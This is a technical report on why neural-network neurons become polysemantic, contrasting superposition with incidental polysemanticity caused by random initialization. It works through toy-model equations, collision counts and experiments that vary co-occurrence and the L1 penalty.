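# Causes of polysemanticity other than superposition

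## What do polysemanticity and superposition mean?

Some neurons in artificial neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They complicate mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its parts. If each neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could label the neurons one at a time and then work out the network's method from the connections between them. But Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

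The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A network may represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. But polysemanticity can also occur in a network with enough neurons to give each property its own, and we need fairly precise definitions to tell the two cases apart.

### Neurons, features and directions

A network passes its input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. A layer of width m has m neurons, so it turns every input into a list of m activations. This list is the activation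 vector, a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in French", but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, which they admitted is slightly circular. Whether a neuron responds to one feature or several depends on which definition is used.

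Much of the research assumes that a network writes each feature along a fixed direction in activation space. If the n features have values x₁, …, xₙ and directions w₁, …, wₙ, the activation vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

If the direction for "dog" lies along one neuron's axis, that neuron alone carries the feature; otherwise, several neurons each carry part of it. A neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic.

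Nothing in this sum favours the neurons' own axes. In a layer without a nonlinear function, such as the word embeddings of a language model, one could rotate every activation vector and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's behaviour, so the layer's axes have no special meaning. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the layer what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Asking what a single neuron means makes sense only in a layer with a privileged basis.

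### The neurons that raised the question

A much-cited example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs, and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article led by Olah, found this mixture by generating several images, each adjusted from random noise until the neuron responded strongly, with an added term that pushed the images to differ from one another. Some showed cats and foxes, others car bodies. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron was responding to a hidden resemblance between the two, since the images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets rather than some shape common to them all.

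Language models have such neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The observation goes back at least to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. For each neuron in an image classifier, they took the 1,000 test images that excited it most, clustered them, and generated one synthetic image per cluster. Neurons in the later hidden layers often looked like an "amalgam" of very different concepts. One neuron's visualization resembled a scuba diver crossed with a turtle. The neuron also responded to whales and sharks, so perhaps it detected "something underwater", but it responded to bells, human faces and trucks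 too. Nguyen and colleagues applied two methods for tracing which pixels had caused the response, and still could not tell whether the neuron detected several different concepts or one shape present in all the images, such as a round outline resembling goggles.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) says these 2016 and 2017 works were perhaps the first to explicitly identify polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. It also notes a counterpart in neuroscience called "mixed selectivity", in which neurons respond to combinations of the variables in a task.

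A car detector led Olah and colleagues to speak of superposition. One InceptionV1 neuron detects cars cleanly by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a clean car detector. They inferred that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, because the network had already isolated the feature before mixing it with others. The circuit shows the mixing, but they only conjectured that its purpose was to save neurons.

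### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues set out to show that superposition can happen at all, and built the smallest network they could to do so. Its input x is a list of n artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

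h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, and b is a bias. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the features that the experimenters declared more important.

When the network had five features and two dimensions, the number of features it stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A comparison model without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

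The reason lies in what happens when the network reads a feature back. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ.

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference. When two directions have a nonzero inner product, one active feature shows up faintly in the reading of the other. In the linear model, every overlap adds error in proportion to the square of the inner product, and this error always cancels the gain from storing an extra feature. A ReLU can remove some of this error. If only feature i is active, at full strength, the error it causes in the reading of feature j is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero when the inner product is negative and the bias is zero, and a slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps. Interference still adds up when several features are active together, but sparsity makes such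 inputs rare. When features are sparse enough, the benefit of storing extra ones outweighs the occasional error.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The features have directions +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂, and each is on (value 1) with probability p, independently of the other. Estimating the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both are on. This decoder accounts for a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however sparse the features are.

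Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Their features were mostly independent of one another, which makes interference pure noise. But interference can help when features are correlated, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the same kind of network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network reconstruct them. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

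### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how well superposition can work and how it fails. The directions are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2), and each pair has an inner product of −½. The readout uses the same three directions followed by a ReLU, with no bias.

| Active features (each with value 1) | Activation vector | Reading before the ReLU | Reading after the ReLU |
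|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (½, √3/2) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, at any strength, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are active, the decoder identifies the right pair but halves their values. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

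*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example with colours, using red, green and blue as the three directions. A dark red (⅓, 0, 0) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔). If at most two of the three colours are ever present, each point in the plane belongs to only one mixture, so the halved values in the middle row come from that simple decoder, not from lost information.

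Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The horizontal one responds to all three features, and the vertical one responds to the second and third with opposite signs.

### Overlap and shortage

The triangle's directions overlap, and it has more recoverable features than dimensions. Directions can overlap without there being more recoverable features than dimensions, though writers on the subject often treat the two properties as one.

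Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if every feature has a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder can recover each of them to within a chosen tolerance. Shi and colleagues observe that a set with no more features than dimensions can satisfy both conditions. For example, two unit vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane have an inner product of ½, so they interfere, but a decoder can still recover both values by solving two equations in two unknowns. This works for every input, without sparsity or a ReLU. The interference in this example was avoidable, because two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, but three can't all be perpendicular to each other.

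Shi and colleagues measure the shortage itself with the packing degree, which is the number of features that meet both conditions divided by the width. A packing degree above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than there can be perpendicular directions. The triangle's packing degree is 1.5 if the features are sparse enough. The formal criterion of Elhage and colleagues, that the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, also separates the two examples, since the matrix has an inverse for the pair at 60 degrees but not for the triangle.

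From here on, "superposition" means having more recoverable features than dimensions, and "overlap" means only a nonzero inner product between two feature directions. Shi and colleagues keep the broader definition of superposition and treat the count of recoverable features as a separate measure. This report uses the narrower definition because, if any overlap counted as superposition, several other causes of polysemanticity would become superposition by definition, and the term would no longer indicate whether a network had run short of neurons.

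### Why the inference runs one way

Superposition forces at least one neuron to be polysemantic. A feature that a decoder can recover from the layer must affect at least one neuron. If we assign each feature to one of the neurons it affects, and there are more features than neurons, then at least two features share a neuron by the pigeonhole principle, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues invoke. The other neurons may still be monosemantic, and both kinds occurred in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The argument also assumes that the features sharing a neuron are unrelated, as the definition of polysemanticity requires.

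Polysemanticity does not imply superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap and there are enough neurons for both. Random initial weights may also leave two features on one neuron while other neurons go unused. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one hypothesis about its cause. The post has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model, and says superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see. Bricken and colleagues, who built their method on the superposition hypothesis, also call superposition "one potential cause" of polysemanticity.

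Counting polysemantic neurons therefore cannot establish superposition. To establish it, we would have to compare the number of recoverable features with the width, and nobody has a list of the features in a trained network.

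## How can random initialization put two features on one neuron?

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) trained a variant of the 2022 toy model with plenty of neurons and still found polysemantic ones, which shows that polysemanticity does not require a shortage of neurons. They call it incidental because it depends on the random weights that training starts from, and the network could have reached an equally low loss without it. Their 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, presents the same idea and adds noise in the neurons as another cause.

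Before training, every neuron has a small random weight for every feature, so for each feature one neuron happens to have the largest weight. Training amplifies these weights. If it also favours sparse activations, the neuron with the largest initial weight tends to take over the feature while the other neurons' weights for it shrink to zero. This is called winner-take-all dynamics. It happens separately for each feature, so one neuron may end up representing both dogs and aeroplanes while another represents nothing.

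### A layer with room to spare

The network is an autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its own input. It has n features and a hidden layer of m neurons, with m at least as large as n. Every training input is one-hot: one feature has the value 1 and all the others are 0. The network computes

h = Wᵀx, x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx).

The feature directions, which were the columns of W in the 2022 model, are now its rows. Lecomte and colleagues call the direction wᵢ the encoding of feature i, and wᵢₖ is its weight on neuron k. The network has no biases and no ReLU on its hidden layer.

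When only feature i is present, the activation vector is wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ). The reconstruction is therefore perfect if every encoding has length 1 and no two encodings have a positive inner product.

A network can meet both conditions by giving each feature its own neuron, or by having two features share a neuron with opposite signs, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. If "dog" has weight +1 on a neuron and "aeroplane" has weight −1, the output ReLU removes the negative value that each feature produces in the other's output. Each neuron can therefore represent zero, one or two features.

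Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement an antipodal pair. It let their networks store extra features, but it doesn't help here because the layer already has room for every feature.

Antipodal pairs also cause two criteria for superposition, which agreed in simpler cases, to give different results. A single pair makes the matrix of inner products non-invertible, so the layer meets Elhage and colleagues' formal criterion even if half of its neurons are unused. But if n ≤ m, the layer is not in superposition in the narrower sense.

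### Three forces on an encoding

The loss adds up the squared reconstruction error over all n inputs, plus an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations:

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ].

The first term is the error in the output for the feature that is present, and the second is the error in the outputs for the absent features. The L1 norm ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in wᵢ. It appears because the activations on input i equal those weights.

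Gradient descent moves each encoding in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If we treat training time as continuous, this gives

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

The exact derivative has a factor of 4 in front of the first two terms. Lecomte and colleagues drop it, which only rescales λ and the unit of time. The three terms are three forces:

- Feature benefit lengthens the encoding until its length is 1. It acts on each weight in proportion to the weight's size.
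- Interference pushes the encoding away from every other encoding that lies within 90 degrees of it.
- Regularization moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, λ, whatever its size.

Since the hidden layer has no ReLU, only the L1 penalty gives it a privileged basis. A vector of length 1 has the smallest L1 norm, 1, when it lies along a single axis, and the largest, √m, when it is spread evenly over all m neurons. In the discussion below *Incidental polysemanticity*, a commenter suggested that removing the penalty would make every neuron highly polysemantic. The reply was that every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature, but that "polysemantic" probably wouldn't mean much in a layer whose axes are arbitrary.

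### How one weight outgrows the rest

Leave interference aside for a moment. The size of a nonzero weight then changes at the rate

d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)(|wᵢₖ| − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²).

As long as the encoding is shorter than 1, weights above the threshold θ grow and weights below it shrink. Subtracting one weight's equation from another's shows that the gap between the two weights grows at a rate proportional to its size. The weights therefore stay in the same order, and the largest at the start is still the largest at the end.

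For example, take an encoding with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and let λ be 0.05. The squared length is 0.84, so the threshold is 0.05/0.16, or about 0.31. The first two weights grow and the third shrinks. As the encoding gets longer, the threshold rises. When the squared length reaches 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and the second weight, still only slightly above 0.4, begins to shrink too. Eventually only the first weight is left, and it settles at about 0.97 rather than 1 because of the penalty.

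The same thing happens in an encoding with thousands of weights. Its length soon reaches a near-balance between feature benefit and regularization, at which

1 − ‖wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖wᵢ‖₁/‖wᵢ‖².

Substituting this into the threshold formula gives θ ≈ ‖wᵢ‖²/‖wᵢ‖₁. This is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more, so it lies between the smallest and largest surviving weights. Some weights are therefore always below the threshold, and they drop out until one remains.

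How long does this take? Let m′ be the number of weights that are still nonzero. Adding up their rates of change, with the length of the encoding close to 1, gives

d‖wᵢ‖₁/dt ≈ −λ(m′ − ‖wᵢ‖₁²) = −cλ‖wᵢ‖₁².

Here c is the variance of the surviving weights' sizes divided by the square of their mean. For normally distributed starting weights, c is about 0.57 at first and rises towards 1 as only the extreme weights survive. If we treat it as constant, the equation has the solution

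‖wᵢ(t)‖₁ = 1/(1/‖wᵢ(0)‖₁ + cλt).

The L1 norm therefore stays near its starting value, of order √m, until about time 1/(λ√m). It then falls as 1/(λt) and reaches 1 at about time 1/λ. Lecomte and colleagues say they can prove this time course up to constant factors, ignoring interference and making assumptions about the distribution of the starting weights.

They also simulated it. Victor Lecomte's script, posted under the username vlecomte as *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*, follows one encoding with m = 100,000 and λ = 0.00001. The weights start as random normal values with a standard deviation of 0.9/√m. The script updates them in time steps of 0.5, deletes each weight when it reaches zero, and stops when one is left. It then plots the L1 norm and the number of surviving weights against the predictions, with all unknown constants set to 1. Those predictions are:

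| Training time | Predicted L1 norm | Predicted number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 316 | 158 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

Since c stays between 0.57 and 1, the true L1 norm should be within a factor of two of the prediction until only a few weights remain. But a simulation of a single encoding can't contain a collision, so it tests only the first half of the explanation.

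### Benign and malign collisions

Interference matters again when the network has many features. At initialization, the inner product of two encodings is a random number with mean zero and a typical size of 1/√m. Together, the other features exert an interference force of order n/m on each encoding, compared with a feature benefit of order 1. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that interference is weak at first whenever m ≥ n. This conclusion is well supported when m is many times n, but when m equals n both forces are of order 1, and the estimate is too rough to show which is larger.

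The early interference also fades quickly. When two encodings have a positive inner product, each pushes the other away, and together these pushes change the inner product at the rate

−(‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²)(wᵢ·wⱼ).

When the lengths are near 1, the inner product decays exponentially within a few units of time, while the L1 norm in the simulation above takes about 316 units to halve.

Interference matters again later, when most weights have vanished and two encodings may share only one neuron, k. Their inner product is then just wᵢₖwⱼₖ, and its sign determines what happens.

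If the two weights have opposite signs, their product is negative, so the ReLU sets the interference to zero and neither weight puts pressure on the other. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision. Both features can stay on the neuron, which makes it polysemantic.

If the two weights have the same sign, each feature's input also triggers the other feature's output, which is called a malign collision. The weight wᵢₖ shrinks at the rate wᵢₖwⱼₖ², and wⱼₖ at the rate wⱼₖwᵢₖ². If the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, the larger one loses 9% of its value per unit of time and the smaller one 36%, so the smaller one reaches zero first. Interference by itself would keep the difference between the squares of the two weights constant, which would leave the larger one at about 0.52. Two exactly equal weights would both go to zero. A feature that loses its weight on this neuron has to rely on another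 neuron where it still has weight.

A layer of three neurons is enough to show how chance leads to sharing. Suppose that three features begin with these weights and that λ is small:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Neuron 1, weight near +1 |
| Aeroplane | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Neuron 1, weight near −1 |
| Bread | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Neuron 3, weight near +1 |

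All three inner products start negative and never become positive, so interference has no effect. Each feature keeps its largest weight. Neuron 1 ends up responding to dogs and aeroplanes, and neuron 2 ends up with no feature.

Moving "aeroplane" to neuron 2 would make every neuron monosemantic, but it wouldn't lower the loss, because a feature encoded along one axis adds the same loss whether or not another feature occupies the negative half of that axis. The starting weights therefore determine which solution the network learns.

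The penalty also keeps the network from drifting from one solution to the other. Suppose the aeroplane encoding turned gradually from the negative side of neuron 1 to the positive side of neuron 2. Reconstruction would stay perfect throughout, since the encoding would keep its length and never come within 90 degrees of the other two. But halfway through, its L1 norm would be √2 instead of 1, so the loss would be about 0.41λ higher. Gradient descent doesn't cross such a barrier, however low it is. The L1 penalty therefore contributes to the sharing in two ways, by concentrating each feature on one neuron and then by keeping it there.

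### How many neurons end up shared

The starting weights are independent and identically distributed, so each neuron is equally likely to have a feature's largest weight. For any two features, the chance that it is the same neuron is 1/m. The chance that the two weights also have opposite signs is half that, or 1/(2m). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

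n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) = n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m).

With 256 features, the formula gives the following numbers if each benign collision produces one shared neuron:

| Neurons (m) | Neurons with two features | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 512 | 32 | 192 | 288 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 224 | 784 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 240 | 1,800 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 248 | 3,844 |

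Even with 16 neurons per feature, about four neurons hold two features each. The expected number of such neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,300 neurons. The same arithmetic applies to the birthday problem, where two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though the year has 365 days.

Lecomte and colleagues trained the full model, with all three forces, on 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to n²/m, and they describe the constant of ¼ as "fairly accurate". In these runs every weight ended up at zero or close to +1 or −1, so the features were not merely lying at an angle to the axes.

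The experiment matters because the theory does not fully explain how the starting weights determine the final ones. The probability of 1/(2m) is exact for the starting weights, and without interference a feature's largest starting weight is certain to be the one that survives. But Lecomte and colleagues have not proved what happens when all three forces act together. A malign collision can remove a feature's largest weight, so that a different neuron ends up representing the feature. They would like to know how likely the largest weight is to stay largest. They suggest studying, for example, a very small λ, for which interference would have its full effect long before the weights began to drop out.

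The formula still works when m is close to n, which is a little surprising. If three features have their largest weights on the same neuron, the formula counts up to two benign pairs, but the neuron can keep only two features in the end. At m = n = 256, the formula gives 64, but only about 40 neurons start with the largest weights of features of both signs.

The features displaced by malign collisions may make up the difference. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, so the layer has 2m places in all. If the n features end up in different places at random, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is

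m × n/(2m) × (n − 1)/(2m − 1) = n(n − 1)/(4m − 2).

This is 63.9 for 256 neurons, almost exactly what the pair count gives. The calculation assumes that displaced features land at random. Nobody has shown that they do, but it would explain why counting the starting collisions works so well.

Shi and colleagues accept the mechanism as established "in stylized settings". The one-hot inputs are perhaps the most important simplification, because the network never has to represent a dog and an aeroplane together and so is never penalized for putting them on the same neuron.

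### Would a wider layer solve the problem?

A layer with as many neurons as features can avoid polysemanticity caused by superposition, but avoiding incidental polysemanticity by width alone requires the number of neurons to grow with the square of the number of features. A layer with 10,000 features would need about 25 million neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one. *Incidental polysemanticity* concludes that adding neurons is a much less realistic remedy for incidental polysemanticity than for superposition.

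That conclusion assumes that no neurons may be shared. The proportion of features that share a neuron is about n/(2m), which is inversely proportional to the width. It is about 50% with one neuron per feature and 5% with ten. Someone who could tolerate a few polysemantic neurons would need far fewer than n² neurons in total.

The way neurons interact during training also affects how much width is needed. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, their training method aligns at least one neuron with every feature. Their theorem requires a width that grows at least as fast as roughly n^1.5, and faster when the features are weak. The proof makes the autoencoder's output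 vanishingly small so that each neuron learns independently of the others. Every feature then needs a neuron that happens to start well placed.

When Chen and colleagues let the neurons interact in simulations, far fewer were enough. Once one neuron had learned a feature, that feature disappeared from the remaining reconstruction error, so training no longer pushed the other neurons to learn it. This result concerns several neurons learning one feature, not one neuron holding two, so it doesn't contradict the n²/(4m) count. But it suggests that requirements based on chance in the starting weights can be much too pessimistic when neurons respond to what the others have learned. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, the only such response is the repulsion between encodings with a positive inner product, which doesn't separate a benign pair.

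Lecomte and colleagues suggest that, because this kind of polysemanticity arises during training, a small intervention might undo it without changing the architecture. One could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same signal, add a little noise to the copies' incoming weights, and continue training. They hope each copy would then take over one of the two features, but they did not test this experimentally. In their toy model it should work about half the time, because each feature would settle on whichever copy the noise favoured, and nothing would stop two features with opposite signs from settling on the same copy again.

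## Does the effect survive more realistic assumptions?

The n²/(4m) count comes from a model with four properties that few real networks combine: one-hot inputs, an L1 penalty, a linear hidden layer, and tied weights (the same matrix maps features into the layer and back out).

The first objection was to the one-hot inputs. In the discussion below *Incidental polysemanticity*, a commenter guessed that the result was very sensitive to the assumption that two features never occur together. If features instead appeared independently, with a probability that was not too small, the commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero with long enough training. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features co-occur very rarely. They expected winner-take-all dynamics to dominate most of the time.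 Neither side had experimental evidence, and the commenter wished the toy model had a setting for how often features co-occur.

### What sharing costs when features occur together

The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose "dog" has weight +1 on neuron 1, "aeroplane" has weight −1 on it, and neuron 2 is idle. Let q be the fraction of each feature's appearances in which the other is also present. When both are present, their activations cancel, so both outputs are zero and the squared error is 2. Elhage and colleagues noted that their antipodal pairs also cannot represent both features at once.

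Now turn the aeroplane encoding by an angle t towards neuron 2, so that it becomes (−cos t, sin t). The network still reconstructs each feature perfectly when it appears alone. When both are present, each output is 1 − cos t, and the squared error falls from 2 to 2cos²t, a gain of about 2t² for small angles. But the aeroplane now activates a second neuron, which adds about λt to the penalty every time it appears. The total change in the loss is

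ΔL(t) = λ[sin t − (1 − 2q)(1 − cos t)] − 2q sin²t ≈ λt − 2qt².

For small enough angles, the linear term is larger than the quadratic one. Any positive λ therefore makes the collision a local minimum, however often the two features co-occur. Without the penalty, every small turn lowers the loss. The slope is zero at exactly t = 0, but a little noise or a small leftover weight is enough to start the turn.

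How hard the minimum is to leave depends on q. With λ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Co-occurrence (q) | Angle at the top of the barrier | Height of the barrier | Loss saved by a full 90° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0.0041 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 37° | 0.0033 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 12° | 0.0010 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.4° | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

At q = 0.1 the barrier is about a thirtieth of its height at q = 0, and a turn of 3° is enough to get past it. Gradient descent in very small steps would still never cross it, but ordinary training might, because it takes larger steps and computes them on random batches of data.

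The algebra assumes that the two encodings have equal lengths, which isn't quite optimal. If the dog encoding is slightly longer, the dog output rises above zero on joint inputs. The network therefore gains by lengthening one encoding and shortening the other, each by about q/4 when q is small. From there, a small turn gains about qt² instead of 2qt². This at most doubles the barrier, and the conclusion still holds because the penalty is still linear in t.

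A more serious limit is that the calculation starts after the collision has formed. While the encodings are still spread over many neurons, a joint input adds error whenever their inner product is nonzero, whether positive or negative. Negative inner products add no error with one-hot data, but with joint inputs they decay over a time of about 1/(2q). The L1 penalty takes a time of about 1/λ to concentrate each feature on one neuron. Joint inputs should therefore separate the two features before they can collide if q is much larger than λ, but if q is much smaller, the collision should form first and then persist.

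So the commenter's claim and the paper's may both be right, for different values of q/λ. Rare co-occurrence is not enough by itself to protect a collision, because the penalty may be even weaker. This rough argument covers only a single pair, and nobody appears to have published a sweep that tests it in a layer with spare neurons.

### Experiments that vary co-occurrence

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) contains the closest test so far, a set of 1,200 training runs on synthetic data. The runs varied feature sparsity, hidden-layer width, and a "gate" that made two particular features co-occur less often. The two features ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions (a cosine below −0.9) in 13 of 240 runs without the gate and 116 of 240 with the gate at its maximum. Among the runs whose loss had levelled off, the counts were 13 of 191 and 113 of 201.

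The effect is large and in the direction the commenter predicted. But the gate also changed how often each feature appeared, so reduced co-occurrence may not be the only reason for the increase. The counts pool layers of different widths, so we can't tell from them how many of the pairs formed even though there was room to keep the features apart.

A small experiment by Prieto and colleagues does cover that case. They trained tied autoencoders, with a ReLU on the output and no activation penalty, on 12 features whose correlations followed a circle. With 6 to 10 hidden neurons, the features formed antipodal pairs. As the width approached 12, the pairs disappeared and the feature directions became perpendicular. This agrees with the calculation for λ = 0, but the experiment used one data distribution with few features, and the width never exceeded the number of features.

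*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a modified sparse autoencoder that can use the positive and negative sides of one unit for two different features. The model often stored two features on one unit when they never occurred together, but did so steadily less often as the features went from mutually exclusive to independent, with no sharp threshold. That experiment kept one pair active at a time. With two or more active, fewer than 5% of pairs still shared a unit cleanly in the narrower version of the model. The architecture is designed to encourage such sharing, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary layers, but the gradual decline is what one would expect if co-occurrence simply makes sharing less favorable.

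Very frequent co-occurrence can have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders develop polysemantic units because two features are very likely to be active together, not because they are positively correlated. This happens because the autoencoder has to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping its code sparse.

The toy model of Lecomte and colleagues has a similar solution, in which two features share a neuron with the same sign. If both have weight 1/√2, then when they appear together the activation is √2 and both outputs are exactly 1. The penalty is 1.41λ, compared with 2λ for two separate neurons. But when only one feature appears, the network outputs 1/2 for both. With λ = 0.01, sharing lowers the total loss only if the features appear together more than about 99.4% of the time. Two features that appear together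 this often could reasonably be called a single feature, so this solution doesn't explain why unrelated features would share a neuron.

### Is the L1 penalty to blame?

The same commenter asked why the penalty was needed, since with one-hot data a benign collision doesn't increase the loss with or without it. The reply was the point about privileged axes in the previous section. In the calculation above, removing the penalty lets the two encodings separate until they are perpendicular, but nothing then aligns them with neurons, so each neuron may still respond to both features.

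The penalty therefore reduces mixing as well as preserving collisions, and which effect matters more depends on the network.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used inputs with about 8 of 512 features active and a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, twice the number of features. Penalizing activations more strongly made the trained networks less polysemantic, but too strong a penalty made them worse at the task.

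Some training runs of that network also ended with mostly polysemantic neurons at the same loss, so frequent co-occurrence and spare neurons don't guarantee monosemantic neurons. But most of these polysemantic neurons responded to a large fraction of all the features, unlike the two-feature collisions of Lecomte and colleagues. The inputs also compressed the 512 features into 64 numbers, so the features already interfered with each other before they reached the hidden layer.

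A later ablation, posted on a personal website, compared the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squares and favours no axis. The networks had 8 features and hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the author trained each configuration from 10 random seeds. Unlike the earlier toy models, they had to compute nonlinear combinations of their inputs, and features in the same group often occurred together. The author trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 units on the hidden activations and measured how much its learned directions overlapped. The main result was that L2 reduced an importance-weighted overlap score by 17.9%, from 8.70 to 7.14.

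That comparison changed two things at once. The L1 networks used ReLU and the L2 networks used GELU, a smoother activation function. The published results do contain one pair of configurations that differ only in the penalty, and three that differ only in whether the starting weights were orthogonal:

| Only change | Held fixed | Overlap score before | Overlap score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | Random start, ReLU, heavy-tailed noise | 9.11 | 8.35 |
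| Random to orthogonal start | L1, ReLU, uniform noise | 8.70 | 8.11 |
| Random to orthogonal start | L1, ReLU, heavy-tailed noise | 9.11 | 8.30 |
| Random to orthogonal start | L2, GELU, uniform noise | 7.14 | 6.49 |

The penalty alone has an effect of 8%, less than half the headline figure. The baseline score had a standard deviation of 1.45 across seeds. If the other configurations varied as much, the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 0.65, so none of these four changes can be clearly distinguished from noise between seeds on its own. The three changes for orthogonal initialization are at least consistent with one another.

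The choice of measure is a bigger problem. The average absolute cosine between the autoencoder's directions ranged from 0.249 to 0.306 across the eight configurations, while random directions in 12 dimensions would average about 0.235. By this measure, none of the networks had directions that overlapped less than random ones would, so it is hard to say that one kind of training disentangled the features.

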